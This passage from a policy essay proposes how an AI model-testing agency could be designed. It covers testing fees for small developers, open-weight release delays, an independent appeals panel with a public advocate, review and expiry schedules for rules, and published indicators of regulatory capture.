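It is better to base the testing requirement on the model and the fee on the developer than to exempt small firms. The FDA, similarly, can waive the fee for a small company's first application, but the company must still show that the drug works. The testing agency could run a short screening test on any model that might be dangerous, and a full test on those that do badly, free of charge for developers below the levy line. Ten free tests a year, at $2 million each, would use a fifth of the agency's budget.

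Open-weight developers need requirements they can meet. The agency could test their models before release, including after retraining designed to remove the safeguards, and then hold them responsible only for copies they control. For a model near the danger threshold, it could ask the developer to offer the model on its own servers for two months before publishing the weights, because the developer can't recall them after a mistake. This would delay some harmless models, which developers may consider unfair, but it may also keep a few dangerous ones from ever becoming downloadable.

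Repeated tests could cost businesses that adapt existing models more than the adaptation itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* recommends a version of an FDA procedure for medical devices, in which a manufacturer gets approval in advance for a defined range of changes. A business could then customise a tested model within that range without a new review. If the companies set the range themselves, they could make it so wide that hardly any change needed testing.

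### Who can appeal

In the original agency, a developer that fails a test must appeal to the board its competitors sit on. An independent panel would be fairer. It could have three members with no ties to any developer and 30 days to decide.

Most appeal systems are open mainly to the companies that a regulator has refused. These systems can correct a decision that is too strict, but hardly anyone can challenge one that is too lenient. Over time, this pushes decisions towards leniency. The public advocate should therefore be able to appeal when a model passes. Competitors could send evidence but not start an appeal, since American airlines kept newcomers out by using their right to object.

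A model that fails would stay off the market while its developer appealed. One that passes could usually go on sale during the advocate's appeal, because the developer could withdraw it later. Open weights can't be withdrawn once they are published, so the agency would have to delay their release for up to 30 days. Appeals also favour companies with large legal departments, so the panel should limit the length of submissions and let small developers ask the agency's technical staff to explain a result.

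Governments must not be able to disable the panel by refusing to appoint its members. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked appointments. Members could stay on after their terms end until they are replaced, though this risks keeping a poor member too long.

### When the rules come up for review

A rule can be permanent, come up for regular review or expire on a fixed date. Expiry dates are a popular safeguard because they stop an outdated rule from protecting incumbents for decades. But they also give companies an easy way to remove a duty, since they only have to block its renewal.

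Renewal deadlines give lawmakers a chance to correct a programme, but they also give the industry another chance to negotiate its terms, as American drug fees illustrate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* says that many of the FDA's fee programmes are permanent, while four, including the one for new medicines, need renewal every five years. If Congress misses the next deadline, on 30 September 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect those four fees, according to BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies.

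The designer can use both methods, choosing between them for each clause by asking who would benefit if it disappeared. The basic duty to test should continue until the board replaces it, with a public review every two years. Exemptions and entry requirements for evaluators should expire after three years, so that the companies that benefit from them have to argue for renewal and the public doesn't have to argue for repeal. Frequent reviews take staff time and invite more lobbying, but AI changes too quickly for a ten-year cycle.

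### Signs that a safeguard is failing

The agency should publish enough data each year for outsiders to notice both kinds of capture.

| Choice | Sign of weakening | Sign of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Duties shrink between drafts for reasons that only one company gave | Small developers' comments get no reply |
| Funding | The public share of the budget falls every year | Payments take a growing share of small developers' revenue |
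| Testing | Repeat tests keep finding more danger than developers reported | No new evaluator has qualified for two years |
| Coverage | Serious incidents involve exempt models | Open-weight models fail more often than equally risky closed ones |
| Appeals | The panel overturns failures but never passes | Small developers wait longer for decisions |
| Review | Exemptions outlast the reasons for them | The board renews entry requirements without new evidence |

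None of these signs proves capture. For example, if no evaluator has qualified for two years, the applicants may have been weak. The agency would have to show their examination results.

### When the safeguards conflict

The redesign protects safety partly by adding delay, and it delays open-weight models more than closed ones. Suppose the old agency took 30 days to check a developer's paperwork. Repeating the tests adds 30 days, and holding open weights for a possible appeal adds 30 more. A closed model now takes up to 60 days and an open-weight model up to 90, not counting any trial period on the developer's servers. Many open-weight developers are challengers to the leading companies, so the measures meant to keep the rules from being weakened also make it harder for them to compete.

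The agency could help challengers by skipping the repeat tests for any model at most slightly more dangerous than one people can already download, but this could gradually undo the safety duty. If each release raised an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the last, ten releases would raise it by 63%, though no single increase would look alarming. The agency should instead compare every model with a fixed baseline that only the board can change, after a consultation, even though some challengers would still have to wait for the repeat tests.

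Public money can remove part of the conflict between safeguards and competition, because it lets the agency test a small developer's model strictly without charging for it. Testing would still cause delay, though, and an open-weight model couldn't be recalled after release. How strict the agency is should therefore depend on how severe the danger is. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, the agency should accept less competition to get a second test. If the worst likely result is a wave of spam, it should let the challenger release the model and correct mistakes later. The leading developers shouldn't decide which dangers count as severe, since they gain from strict rules on open weights and light rules on their own products.
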